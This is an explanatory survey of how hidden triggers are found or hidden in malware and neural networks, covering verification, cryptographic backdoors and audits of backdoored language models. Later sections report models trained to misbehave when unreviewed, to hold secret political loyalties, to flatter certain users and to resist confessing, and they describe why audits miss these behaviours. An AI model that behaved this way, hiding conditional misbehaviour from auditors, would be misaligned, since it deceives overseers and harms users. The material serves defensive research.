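Trigger inversion has no such guarantee. Suppose the search starts at p = 0.2 and q = 0.5. Unit a is off, so a small change to p has no effect, and the search can only darken q. When q reaches 0.3, unit b switches off too. The score is now −1, and no small change to either pixel improves it, so the search fails, although brightening p to 0.9 would have worked. A search that started at p = 0.7 would have found the trigger.

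In larger networks, a search almost always has something to adjust, but it can still settle on a poor pattern, as *Pick your Poison* reports for Neural Cleanse.

### Why an analyst can't try every pattern

Each additional unit can double the number of patterns. A network with 100 units has up to 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Solving all of them at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years.

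The worm avoids this growth by exiting at the first failed check, but a network computes every unit for every input. Many patterns are infeasible, and a good solver can discard large groups of them at once, but the number left may still be enormous.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) states that verifying even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete. For problems of this kind, a proposed solution is quick to check, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. An analyst can check a suspected trigger by running the network on it, but finding one, or proving that none exists, may take time that grows exponentially with the number of units.

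In theory, networks are still easier to solve than programs. An ordinary image classifier has no loops and a finite number of patterns, so a search through all of them would eventually end. Turing's proof that no method can tell, for every program, whether it finishes doesn't apply to such a classifier.

Katz and colleagues reduced the work by delaying the choice between on and off. Their solver, Reluplex, starts with the linear parts of the problem and lets units temporarily break the ReLU rule. It then corrects the violations one at a time. It considers a unit's two cases separately only when the corrections aren't enough, and many units never need this.

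Reluplex was tested on 45 prototype networks, each with 300 ReLUs, for avoiding collisions between aircraft. It proved, for example, that the networks never report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close and on a collision course. Earlier tools could handle only 10 to 20 units in a single hidden layer. However, the aircraft networks have just five inputs, such as speed and course, while even a small image of a digit has 784 pixels.

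### Following the path of one image

Gopinath, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks*, avoided path explosion by analysing only the path that one image takes. Their tool, DeepCheck, translates a network into an ordinary program with an if statement for each ReLU. It runs the program on the image and records which units are on. It then turns one pixel into a variable and uses a solver to look for a brightness that leaves the same units on but changes the network's answer.

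In one example, DeepCheck found that turning a single pixel black made a small digit classifier, which had correctly recognised an image of a 3, classify it as an 8. Finding that pixel by trying pixels in order took 346 attempts. DeepCheck can also rank pixels by how strongly they affect the classification along the image's path, and this pixel ranked 21st. When Gopinath and colleagues let two pixels vary, 93 of the 741 pairs they tried changed the classification.

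If the solver finds no suitable brightness for a pixel, that proves only that no value works while every unit stays on or off as before. Another value might switch a unit and change the network's answer. Even along one path, a formula with a single variable could strain the solvers of the time.

DeepCheck's results are also not triggers, because each applies to only one image. A trigger has to work on many images, and each image switches on different units. For a network with 30 units, five images could have up to 2¹⁵⁰ combinations of on/off patterns.

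### Proving that no small patch works

To prove that a network has no backdoor, a tool needs a precise description of the triggers it is ruling out. Pham and Sun (2022), in *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, considered a patch of 3 × 3 pixels that covers the same part of every image and always looks the same. The nine pixels can have any brightness. On a 28 × 28 image of a digit, the patch has 676 possible positions.

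Their method calculates a range certain to include every value a unit could take, instead of going through the on/off patterns one by one. In the two-unit network, suppose q is 1 and p could be anything. Then a is between 0 and 0.4, b is 0.7, and the score is between −2.4 and −0.8. The score can't rise above 0, so changing p can't produce the target class. In larger networks, the calculated ranges are often wider than the real ones, and the method may then reach no conclusion.

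If a trigger has to work on every image, the tool can stop checking a position as soon as it finds one image whose classification no patch there could change to the target class. If it finds such an image for every position, it reports "safe".

Pham and Sun tested 51 digit classifiers, all trained on clean images. Most had three to five hidden layers of 10 to 50 units, and the largest had three layers of 1,024. Each network had ten possible targets, making 510 cases in total, and the tool proved 455 of them safe. Checking the largest network took almost four hours.

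"Safe" here means only that no patch works on all the chosen test images, of which there were at most 100 per case. A patch that failed on only one image would still be a very effective backdoor, so Pham and Sun added a statistical test to rule out any patch with a success rate of, say, 90 per cent. Such a patch would work on all five images in a random set with a probability of at least 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. If the network had such a backdoor, the tool could therefore prove at most 41 per cent of these sets safe. If it proves clearly more than 41 per cent safe, the analyst can conclude, with a small chance of error, that no such patch exists.

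With this test, the tool cleared three of six networks for all ten targets, and a fourth for nine. It took 32 minutes for a network with three layers of 10 ReLUs and 5.7 hours for one with five layers of 50. Ruling out patches with an 80 per cent success rate was harder, and more cases timed out. In one network with no planted backdoor, the tool found patches that reached this rate for two targets.

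Pham and Sun also planted a white square in 45 networks. The backdoor worked well enough to test in 33 of them, and the tool recovered the exact square in all 33, taking 50 seconds on average. But Pham and Sun had selected test images on which the square was known to work, which an analyst who didn't know the trigger couldn't do.

A proof for 3 × 3 patches also covers any shape that fits inside the square, but not a photo filter, a warped image or a pattern that changes from image to image. Pham and Sun expect their method to give no answer for triggers that cover the whole image, because so many pixels could vary that the ranges would become too wide.

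### When a timeout looks like a proof

*VPN* (Sun, Usman and colleagues, 2022) uses existing verifiers to look for the same kind of trigger. It takes one image and uses a verifier to search for patch values that produce the target class. It then tries the patch on other images. If the patch doesn't work on enough of them, VPN excludes those exact values and runs the verifier again.

On a traffic-sign network with 139,515 parameters, the verifier took 85 minutes to find a patch that made the network classify more than 30 per cent of test images as "turn right". The same patch worked on 60 per cent when applied to a larger network trained on the same poisoned images. An owner could therefore train a small network on the same data, find a trigger there and test it on the large one. This can confirm a backdoor, but a proof that the small network is clean doesn't necessarily hold for the large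 one.

For the digit networks, Sun and colleagues set VPN to stop at the first patch that worked on any one of 16 images. The patches it found in backdoored networks still worked on about 95 to 97 per cent of test images. VPN also found a patch in a clean network that worked on 57 per cent of images.

VPN can in principle prove a network free of such triggers, but Sun and colleagues don't report a network for which it did. The published procedure also returns the same result, "invalid", whether the verifier proves that no patch exists or the search reaches its time limit. If enough images produce this result, VPN reports that the network is free of poisoning. That verdict is a proof only if none of the searches ran out of time.

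### What verifiers could do by 2026

Verifiers have improved a great deal since Reluplex. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that three tools solved all 186 tasks on the aircraft networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per task. Some of these tasks originally took days, and others never finished.

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, also solved all 18 tasks on VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Yet it solved only 63 per cent of 60 tasks on much smaller image networks, a set designed to include very hard ones. In a larger set of 60,000 tasks on the same networks, about 5 per cent were still unsolved after 1,000 seconds.

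Size alone therefore doesn't determine how hard a network is to verify. If the permitted changes to an image are tiny, most units stay on or stay off for all of them, so the verifier doesn't have to consider both cases for those units. One of the competition's benchmarks makes networks harder to verify by altering units that never switch so that they do switch, without changing the network's output.

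The competition's main image tasks test whether small changes to a single picture can alter its classification. A trigger can completely change the pixels it covers and has to work on many pictures, so scores on these tasks don't show how well the tools would find or rule out a backdoor. They show even less about chatbots, because the competition's vision transformers, which use the same basic design as language models, had only two or three layers.

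A verifier can also be wrong. Ladner and colleagues counted one incorrect or unsupported answer from α,β-CROWN, but 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer tasks, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. But the α,β-CROWN team had designed that set of tasks and left out nearly all those with known counterexamples, so the set was unlikely to expose a false proof. The competition doesn't yet require proofs that others can check, although the organisers hope to require them eventually.

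### What each kind of search returns

Verification is closer to symbolic execution than to trigger inversion, even though it works on networks:

| | Symbolic execution of a program | Verification of a network | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input needed | The program and a choice of inputs to treat as variables | The weights, clean images and a suspected target | Usually the weights, clean inputs and a suspected target |
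| Assumed form of trigger | A condition on the chosen inputs | A patch of known size, the same on every image | A small patch, a change in features or a short string, depending on the method |
| Output | The condition for one path, and a trigger value | Patch values that work | A pattern that works, often not the attacker's |
| What a failed search proves | No input follows the path, if the formula is unsatisfiable | No such patch works on the tested images, if the verifier finishes | Nothing |
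| How to check a find | Run the program on the trigger value | Add the patch to new images | Try the pattern on new inputs, and compare with clean networks |

A failed optimisation doesn't rule out a trigger the way an unsatisfiable formula rules out a path, because the search may have started in the wrong place, stopped too early or looked for the wrong kind of trigger. Repeating the search from many starting points makes it less likely to miss a simple trigger, but the analyst doesn't know by how much. A solver or verifier that runs out of time proves nothing either, but the analyst at least knows that it didn't finish.

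A trigger found in a network is also weaker evidence of deliberate design than one found in a program. If the worm floods a website when its clock reads 10:06 on 9 November, someone wrote the code that does this. But a network may have learned from clean images to classify any digit with a certain patch as a 2, so a verifier can prove that the patch works without showing that anyone planted it.

### Forcing a unit instead of changing the input

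The neural network counterpart of forced execution is to set the values of units inside the network directly, whether or not any input would produce them, and see what the network does. ABS, for example, raises one neuron's value and checks whether the output for some class jumps. In a language model, an analyst can add a list of numbers to the values in one layer as the model generates text, a technique called steering.

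Xiangyu Zhang of Purdue University co-wrote X-Force, PMP, ABS and BAIT, and Yousra Aafer co-wrote PMP and ABS. The same research group therefore worked on forced execution for malware and on finding backdoors in neural networks. This doesn't prove that one method inspired the other, and ABS's full name, "artificial brain stimulation", suggests a different inspiration.

Forcing a unit can reveal a behaviour without the analyst finding an input that activates it. But the main objection to forced execution applies here too, because the forced values may be ones that no input can produce. In the two-unit network, if the second pixel is white, the score can't rise above −0.8 whatever the first pixel is. If an analyst forces unit a to 1, the score becomes 1.6 and the network gives the target class. But a can't exceed 0.4 for any real image, so the analyst has found an infeasible path rather than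 a trigger.

The objection is stronger for networks than for programs. A branch in a program has only two outcomes, and the code behind it exists even if the path to it is infeasible. But a unit in a network can be set to any number, including values far outside those it took during training, so the forcing alone may produce the result. If a steered language model writes "I HATE YOU", that doesn't show it was trained to, because strong enough steering might make a clean model write the same words.

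ABS and FeatureRE guard against this by looking for a change to the image that has the same effect inside the network. For a small network, an analyst could also use a verifier to check whether any input produces the forced values, as Peng and colleagues proposed giving the predicates of forced paths to a solver. Forcing was meant to avoid searching for an input, but for a large language model the analyst would have to find a prompt that produces the behaviour without steering.

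## Triggers protected by cryptography

When a constraint solver times out, a faster solver or a longer run might still find the trigger value. Cryptography can rule this out, because it relies on calculations that nobody knows how to reverse in a practical amount of time. How much an analyst can still recover depends on whether the attacker used cryptography to hide the trigger value, hide the payload, or control who can set the payload off.

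### Functions that are hard to reverse

A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to reverse. Suppose someone picks a random input x of length n and reveals only f(x). Then f is one-way if every efficient algorithm has only a negligible chance of finding an input that gives the same result. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. "Negligible" means that as n grows, the chance eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and so on for every power.

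Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but cryptographers have designed many functions that nobody has managed to reverse. Hash functions such as SHA-1 are the usual examples. They turn an input of almost any length into a short string of fixed length. A tiny change to the input gives a completely different string, so a guess that is nearly right looks no better than one that is completely wrong.

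The developers of the early malware analysis tools knew that their tools would fail against such functions. Moser and colleagues write that their rewinding system can't work out the original data from a hash. They suggest changing only the tested value. This would reach more code, but it could follow infeasible paths and would no longer show which input leads to that code. They also suggest treating frequent unsolvable branches as a warning sign. That could help an analyst decide what to examine, although ordinary software also uses hashes, for example to check passwords.

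An analyst can skip the unsolved comparison in the SHA-1 check that Brumley and colleagues describe. This reveals the payload but not the trigger value. X-Force similarly exposed the commands of dg003.exe without reversing its private decoder. Any part of the payload that doesn't use the hashed input can run on ordinary values.

### When guessing still works

Suppose the November worm combined the day, hour, month and minute into one value, hashed it, and compared the result with a stored hash. The numbers 9, 10, 11 and 6 would no longer appear in its instructions. An analyst couldn't find them one at a time, because there would be only one comparison.

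But a one-way function protects an input only if the input is hard to guess, and the clock has only 535,680 combinations. The analyst can copy the hash calculation out of the worm and apply it to each combination. At a million hashes a second, this takes about half a second, whereas running the worm on each combination would take 124 days.

A random 128-bit value has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities. Even at a trillion guesses a second, trying them all would take about ten billion billion years. The analyst would need to find a weakness in the hash function or get the value from somewhere else, such as a recording of the attacker's network traffic.

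Many triggers fall between these extremes. A command word or file name can be long, but people tend to choose recognisable ones, so an analyst can try a dictionary first. Taint tracking helps by showing which inputs go into the hash.

Hashing also limits the attacker to exact matches. Blaster tests whether the day is above 15, a condition with no single value to hash. If an attacker accepts many values instead, guessing one of them is easier.

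### Payloads that stay encrypted

Forced execution can get past a hashed comparison because the payload's instructions are still in the program. An attacker can prevent this by encrypting the payload with a key derived from the trigger value and leaving both the key and the value out of the program.

The idea of deriving a key from a program's surroundings is older than the malware tools. *Environmental Key Generation towards Clueless Agents* (Riordan and Schneier, 1998) described several ways to do it, mainly for mobile agents, which are programs that move between computers to carry out a task for their owner. Someone who captured and examined an agent protected this way would not learn its exact purpose.

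Ten years later, *Impeding Malware Analysis Using Conditional Code Obfuscation* (Sharif, Lanzi and colleagues, 2008) presented a way to automate this kind of encryption for malware. The tool takes a program's source code, encrypts code that runs only for a particular input value, and removes the key. In experiments on existing malware, it could hide a significant portion of the code behind triggers. Sharif and colleagues designed it to test multipath exploration, symbolic execution and forced execution, which can find such code without knowing the trigger value if the code isn't encrypted.

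Suppose the worm's attack routine is encrypted in this way, and an analyst forces the date check on 3 April. The worm derives a key from the wrong date, and decryption produces meaningless bytes that will probably crash the program. Forcing a branch changes which instruction runs next, but it can't supply the right key. Symbolic execution doesn't help either, because the routine's instructions are still encrypted.

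RAMBO can unpack ordinary packed programs because they contain everything needed to decrypt themselves, but it can't make a program produce a key that depends on an unknown input.

Guessing works here under the same conditions as for a hash. If the key depends only on the worm's four clock fields, an analyst can try each of the 535,680 possible keys until one produces working code. A successful guess reveals both the trigger value and the payload. If guessing fails, the analyst knows only that the program contains an encrypted block, how large it is, and which inputs determine the key. If the analyst can find a computer where the trigger has already occurred, a memory image from it might contain the decrypted code.

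Gauss, spyware that the anti-virus company Kaspersky reported in 2012, used this kind of protection outside research. One of its components carried a payload encrypted with a key that depended on the infected computer's configuration. Kaspersky's analysts tried millions of likely combinations without success and publicly asked cryptographers for help. Analysts could study the rest of Gauss, including code that stole passwords, but nobody appears to have published the decrypted payload, and its purpose is still not publicly known.

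### Checks that only the key holder can pass

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The owner signs messages with a secret key, and anyone can check the signatures with the matching public key. Neither the public key nor valid signatures on other messages help anyone forge a signature on a new message.

If a program runs its payload only after receiving a signed command, an analyst can read the payload, the signature check and the public key. The analyst therefore knows the exact trigger condition: the command must have a valid signature under that key. But producing such a command requires the secret key, which the attacker never has to put in the program.

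A secret key protected the trigger of the backdoor in XZ Utils, a set of compression tools used on many Linux systems. On affected computers, the backdoor interfered with the program that handles remote logins and would run commands from whoever held the key. Andres Freund, a software engineer, announced in March 2024 that someone had hidden it in two recent releases. He found it after noticing that logins were taking about half a second longer than usual, not by searching for its trigger.

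Once analysts knew where to look, they could work out what the backdoor did. They could also replace the public key in a test copy with their own and watch the payload run. This is similar to forced execution, because it exposes the behaviour by changing the check. Replacing the key didn't let them send a working command to an unmodified copy, but the owners of affected computers didn't need to do that. They could check the version number and install a different release.

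| | Hashed comparison | Encrypted payload | Signature check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can an analyst read the payload? | Yes | Only with the key | Yes |
| Does forced execution reach it? | Yes | No, only encrypted or wrongly decrypted bytes | Yes |
| Can guessing find a trigger value? | If there are few candidates | If there are few candidates | No |
| What does one recorded trigger value give the analyst? | A value that works again | The payload and a value that works again | No way to sign a different command |

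### Undetectable backdoors in neural networks

A neural network can contain a signature check too, because a large enough network can carry out any fixed calculation. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) used this to study what a dishonest company could hide in a classifier it trains for a customer. In their example, a bank orders a classifier for loan applications. The classifier performs well on the bank's tests, but the company keeps a secret key that it can use to alter any application slightly, perhaps by changing the last digits of the amount, so that the classifier approves the loan.

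Let h be an honestly trained classifier and h̃ a backdoored one, each of which answers +1 or −1. With the key, the company can turn an input x into a nearby input x′ for which h̃(x′) = −h̃(x). The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test A, the difference

|Pr[A(h) = 1] − Pr[A(h̃) = 1]|

is negligible, where A gives the answer 1 when it reports a backdoor. Such a test flags backdoored classifiers almost exactly as often as honest ones. The definition also depends on what the observer can see. A black-box observer can only submit inputs and read the answers, while a white-box observer also has the network's weights.

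Goldwasser and colleagues proved results for three constructions:

| | Signature backdoor | Random Fourier features | Random ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which classifiers? | Any | One hidden layer of cosine units with random weights | One hidden layer of ReLUs with random weights |
| Who can't detect it? | A black-box observer | A white-box observer | A white-box observer |
| What does the proof assume? | One-way functions exist | Certain problems about grids of points (lattices) are hard, even for quantum computers | Finding a faint pattern in a few dimensions of noisy data is hard |

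In the signature backdoor, a signature check runs alongside the ordinary classifier and overrides its output when part of the input is a valid signature for the rest. Someone who has the weights but not the secret key can't efficiently find even one input on which the original and backdoored classifiers differ, so trigger inversion can't find a trigger value. However, Goldwasser and colleagues didn't try to hide the check from someone who examines the weights. An inspector might recognise it but be unable to produce a valid signature, as with XZ Utils.

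Even that inspector cannot detect the random-feature backdoors. In the Fourier version, the company follows the agreed training procedure on the customer's own data and cheats only when it generates the random numbers for the first layer. Under the lattice assumption, no efficient test can tell these numbers from honestly generated ones. The same small change triggers the backdoor on every input, which is a disadvantage for the attacker because anyone who compares one triggered input with its original can work out the change and reuse it.

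Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, the backdoors they constructed in classifiers are undetectable. They conclude more generally that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible, but many other backdoors can be detected, including all six that Wang, Yao and colleagues planted to test Neural Cleanse. The white-box results are for networks with a single hidden layer whose random weights never change, whereas most modern networks have many layers, and training adjusts all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues call the Fourier construction a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training.

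"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" shows that signature backdoors can survive further training. An attacker can rebuild any network, with one extra layer, so that it gives the same outputs but gradient-based training doesn't change it at all. The owner therefore can't rely on a little additional training to remove the backdoor.

The theorems also describe what happens as the networks and their keys grow. They don't give a size at which detection becomes impractical, so a verifier might still analyse a small network completely.

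A customer could prevent the company from cheating in its choice of random numbers by supplying the numbers and demanding a proof that the company used them. Producing that proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. The proof also doesn't help a customer who depends on the company to choose the training method.

Researchers have since extended cryptographic backdoors to language models.

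### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An owner may be able to remove a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing your hands, which removes any germs and does no harm if there are none.

They illustrate the method with a program that adds and subtracts numbers modulo n, keeping only the remainder after division by n. The program gives wrong answers for 15 per cent of inputs, scattered at random. To add x and y safely, the owner picks a random number u, uses the program to calculate x + u and y − u, and then uses it to add the two results. The u cancels out. For example, with n = 100, x = 20, y = 30 and u = 77, the program calculates 97 and 53. These add up to 150, which leaves a remainder of 50.

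Each calculation makes three requests, so the chance that at least one goes wrong is at most about 45 per cent. The owner repeats the calculation with new values of u and takes the most common answer, which is almost certainly right after enough repetitions. A wrong answer planted by an attacker for 20 + 30 would hardly matter, because the owner almost never asks the program for that sum directly.

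Goldwasser and colleagues' 2024 paper extends this to machine learning. If the correct answers are close to a linear function of the input, the owner can calculate the prediction for a suspicious input from the model's answers at several random points. Each point looks like ordinary data, and the model has to be accurate on ordinary data to pass the customer's tests. The paper has similar results for polynomials and for a class of yes/no functions that includes shallow decision trees. None of these methods requires the model's weights.

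The proofs don't assume that the suspect model is trustworthy, but they do require the correct answers to follow a simple pattern. Nobody has shown that the correct answers in face recognition or question answering follow one. The paper also proves that no such method can work for every distribution of data, so some assumption is unavoidable. If the pattern is simple enough, the owner could train a new model instead, which is why the paper requires removal to use fewer resources than learning from scratch. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work on real models.

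The 2022 paper proposed a defence that places fewer restrictions on the task. It adds random noise to the input several times and averages the model's answers. This works only if the noise is larger than the change that triggers the backdoor. The 2024 paper points out that an attacker can make the model answer wrongly throughout the area around a chosen input, so averaging the answers for nearby inputs also gives the wrong result.

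### Why poisoned labels can't hide a key

Many attackers can only add examples to a network's training data and can't choose its weights or random numbers. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that these attackers can't protect a trigger cryptographically if the labels are the only part of the training that depends on the secret trigger condition.

To install the backdoor by training, the model has to learn the trigger condition from labelled examples. A defender with as many labelled examples of the same kind can run the same training and get a model that recognises triggers equally well. A condition that is too hard for the defender to recover from these examples is therefore also too hard for the attacker to install by training.

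Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023, and the attacker held a secret list of 16 weights. An input was a trigger if the weighted sum of its numbers, modulo 1,024, was at least 512. In the easy version, the sum depended on only one number in the list. In the hard version, all 16 weights were random.

With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the backdoored models distinguished new triggers from other inputs with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy in the easy version, and the defender's models did so with 85 to 93 per cent. In the hard version, both stayed at about 50 per cent, which is no better than guessing. The backdoored models still classified 82 to 87 per cent of their own training examples correctly, so they had memorised examples without learning the rule. This supports the theory for the usual way of training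 language models, but a list of 16 numbers is too short to test cryptographic strength.

The proof also assumes that the defender has a representative collection of inputs labelled as triggers or harmless, which an analyst with a suspect model rarely has. In the test with secret weights, half of all possible inputs were triggers, but an analyst would almost never find a triggering input by chance if the trigger were as narrow as the November worm's. Kaneko acknowledges that collecting the examples is a separate problem, which an attacker can make hard.

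In another experiment, the backdoor responded only when all of its chosen strings, up to ten, appeared in a prompt. The defender used PICCOLO to propose likely triggers and ran the backdoored model to label them. For one or two strings, this worked as well as having the correct labels. For three to eight strings, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples, and for ten strings, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples. PICCOLO was also searching for a known target, "I HATE YOU", and an analyst might not know the target.

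Kaneko's result is consistent with the undetectability theorems, because the backdoors in those theorems enter through the weights or the random numbers. For attackers with that much control, Kaneko cites a 2025 result by Christiano and colleagues, who proved that a defender can efficiently recognise triggers as they arrive if the backdoored function comes from a class that is easy to learn. They also proved, under a strong assumption about how well code can be disguised, that no efficient defence works for functions in general.

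### Cryptographic backdoors outside research

Attackers have used cryptographic triggers in real software, including Gauss and the XZ Utils backdoor. The cryptographic backdoors for neural networks that Kaneko lists all come from research papers.

This is weak evidence that nobody has used one, since inspection would not reveal a backdoor that is undetectable even to a white-box observer. It would probably be discovered only if someone leaked the key or noticed a triggered input. But most attackers have little reason to use one while simpler backdoors work. A cryptographic backdoor in the weights makes more sense for a dishonest supplier, who controls the whole training process and expects the customer to inspect the model.

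## Triggers defined by meaning or spread over many steps

A semantic trigger depends on what the input means, such as its topic, its apparent date or the kind of person asking, so a huge number of inputs can activate it. This makes it hard to recover, because most inversion methods look for a single string or patch. A cryptographic trigger, by contrast, is hard to find because only one exact value works and a near miss gives no clue to that value.

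In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) built five language models of this kind. Each behaved well unless its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) indicated that nobody would review its answers. One wording was "responses are returned directly to the user without any review", and similar wordings also worked. When triggered, one of the models stopped warning users about obvious dangers.

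### Why inversion looks for the wrong thing

Trigger inversion searches for one small addition that produces the target output on many inputs. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, it assumes that the trigger is consistent and small in feature space, which was true of more than half of the programme's datasets. It can struggle when several triggers lead to the same target, or when the trigger looks like ordinary data. A semantic trigger causes both problems, because each wording acts as a separate trigger and can be an ordinary sentence.

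A search on one of Kane and colleagues' models might still find a trigger value, such as the phrase "nobody checks this", but a filter that blocked that phrase would let every paraphrase through. NetSky's three-hour window also contains many trigger values, but a short formula describes all of them. Nobody can write such a formula over tokens for "the prompt implies that nobody is checking". An analyst can state that condition in English, but a person or another model then has to judge whether each input meets it.

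Some semantic triggers are part of an input's meaning rather than text added to it. If a model misbehaves when a biography implies that the user is a software engineer, adding a phrase to a nurse's biography may only make it contradictory. The payload can also lack fixed wording that a search could target. Kane and colleagues' models, for example, showed behaviours like flattery and laziness.

### Triggers that never appeared in training

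Sometimes even the attacker can't list the inputs that will activate a trigger. Price and colleagues (2024) trained language models to misbehave when a prompt described events that happened after the models' training data ended. Nobody knows at the end of training what those events will be. A tester who uses only old material would never activate the trigger, but one who added current news to the prompts probably would.

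Betley and colleagues (2025) created what they call inductive backdoors, where the trigger is absent from the training data and the model learns it by generalising. In one experiment, they trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second film. When they told it that the year was 1984, the year of the first film, it adopted the goals of that film's killer. Screening the training data for suspicious phrases would not have revealed this trigger, and Microsoft's scanner, which looks for triggers in memorised training text, could not have extracted it.

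Image classifiers had a similar problem earlier. *Sleeper Agent* (2021), which is unrelated to Anthropic's models of that name, describes an attack whose trigger is absent from the training images. Neural Cleanse detected none of the backdoored classes in the paper's trials, though the paper acknowledges that Neural Cleanse was not designed for this kind of attack.

A model can also acquire such a condition without an attacker. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were harmless and contained no fish. They then asked the model questions that had nothing to do with cooking, and counted harmful or hostile answers:

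| Ordinary question | Bad answers | Sea-themed version | Bad answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to make a quick buck | 0% | The same, in the maritime industry | 4.3% |
| Bored on a road trip | 0% | Bored on a fishing trip | 8.7% |
| Guests for a dinner party | 0% | Guests for a seafood dinner party | 1.4% |

Even a tester who guesses the topic could miss behaviour this rare. Someone who asked the maritime question ten times would have a 64 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong.

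The condition can also be an output format. Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on ordinary conversations mixed with insecure code. On standard questions, bad answers stayed below 0.4 per cent for mixtures with up to 90 per cent insecure code. When they told a model whose mixture had only 20 per cent insecure code to format its answers as a Python string, the rate rose to 22.3 per cent. Training a model on 10,000 examples of good behaviour after the insecure code didn't remove the effect.

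In another experiment, they added statements to the training prompts that made the bad behaviour seem acceptable. Similar statements, including some with the opposite meaning, later set off misbehaviour. These models had learned something closer to "this looks like the training examples" than to any idea a person would name. An analyst who recovers a simple description of a trigger, such as "questions about the sea", may therefore be wrong about which prompts activate it.

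### Audits that were told the condition and still failed

The most discouraging results are in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026), which trained three sizes of Qwen-2.5 to be secretly loyal to one politician. When a user seemed to hold extreme views, and acting on them would help the politician, the model encouraged the user to act. In new test conversations, it did this about 70 per cent of the time when the condition held, at most 2.5 per cent of the time when it was absent, and at most 1 per cent of the time when the conversation concerned a different politician.

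Lamerton and Roger audited the models with five techniques that need only the ability to send prompts. These included asking about the loyalty directly, writing the start of the model's answer for it, and letting it write the user's messages. They collected 30 answers for each combination of model, technique and level of auditor knowledge. No technique found anything when the auditor knew only that models can have secret loyalties, or when the auditor also knew what kind of user would activate the loyalty. When the auditor knew the politician instead, the best combination of model and technique found the loyalty in five of 30 answers (17 per cent).

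With only 30 answers, a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of almost 10 per cent. Surprisingly, though, knowing the activation condition made no difference. One likely reason is that most of the techniques try to make a model reveal its loyalty, and mentioning a condition in a question is not the same as meeting it. The condition also has two parts, and the auditor still did not know one of them, the politician.

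Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations with a model, also failed to activate the loyalty until it was given both parts. It then succeeded in 40 to 50 per cent of its 20 conversations with each model. However, the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70 per cent of conversations before Lamerton and Roger had trained it, so an auditor would need a copy without that training for comparison.

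They suggest testing every plausible combination of activation condition and politician. With 100 of each and 20 conversations per combination, that would take 200,000 conversations, which would then have to be judged. They think this search would take too many resources unless the auditor can first narrow the list.

Auditing may be easier with access to the training data. Lamerton and Roger used another language model to rate how concerning samples of the data were. When poisoned examples made up 12.5 per cent of the data, five of the seven samples with the highest rating were poisoned. At 3.125 per cent, one of the three samples with the highest rating was poisoned. These counts are tiny, but one correctly flagged sample may be enough to start an investigation. This check would probably miss an inductive backdoor, because its training examples look harmless individually.

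### Audits that found the condition

In *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), an automated investigator found a trigger based on the kind of user. The benchmark has 56 models with hidden behaviours. Some of them give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behave normally with everyone else. The investigator was a language model that could chat with each of these models and then submit ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

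Ordinary chatting rarely revealed the favouritism, and tools that examine a model's internal values didn't help. The investigator succeeded with a tool that made the model write many user messages. The imaginary users often claimed to work at Anthropic, so the investigator posed as researchers from different AI companies and saw that the model treated them differently. The investigator identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

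Microsoft's scanner uses a similar leak, but it extracts repeated strings, while the investigator reads the messages for their meaning. As with the scanner, frequent training examples may have made the leak more likely. Half of the fine-tuning conversations for one of the two models demonstrated the behaviour.

The result also depends on how well a model has learned to conceal its behaviour. Across all 14 behaviours, ordinary chatting succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs and the best tool in 58 per cent. But for models trained on example conversations and then given the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing, no tool improved on chatting by more than 2.1 percentage points.

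### Testing how quickly a model learns the behaviour

An auditor who suspects a particular behaviour can look for it without knowing the trigger. Kane and colleagues' method, limited-parameter finetuning, trains the suspect model on blatant examples of the behaviour but updates only a small fraction of its parameters. A model that already shows the behaviour in some hidden context should need less change to show it everywhere. They measure this with a ratio:

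R = score after training a fraction of the parameters / score after training all of them

The score measures how strongly the model shows the behaviour on new prompts. An earlier large-scale search had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B falsely claim to have run code, but none that made it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. With 5 per cent of the adjustable parameters, R was 0.64 for the false claims and 0 for the other two behaviours.

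The method also separated the five models with the "no review" trigger from matching models without it. Kane and colleagues had first tried ten prompting attacks, collecting 100 answers per model for each, but the two groups showed the hidden behaviour at indistinguishable rates. They later trained each of the five models on all five behaviours, without using matching clean models, and four learned their own hidden behaviour most readily. The exception was the model whose hidden behaviour was laziness, which none of the five learned well.

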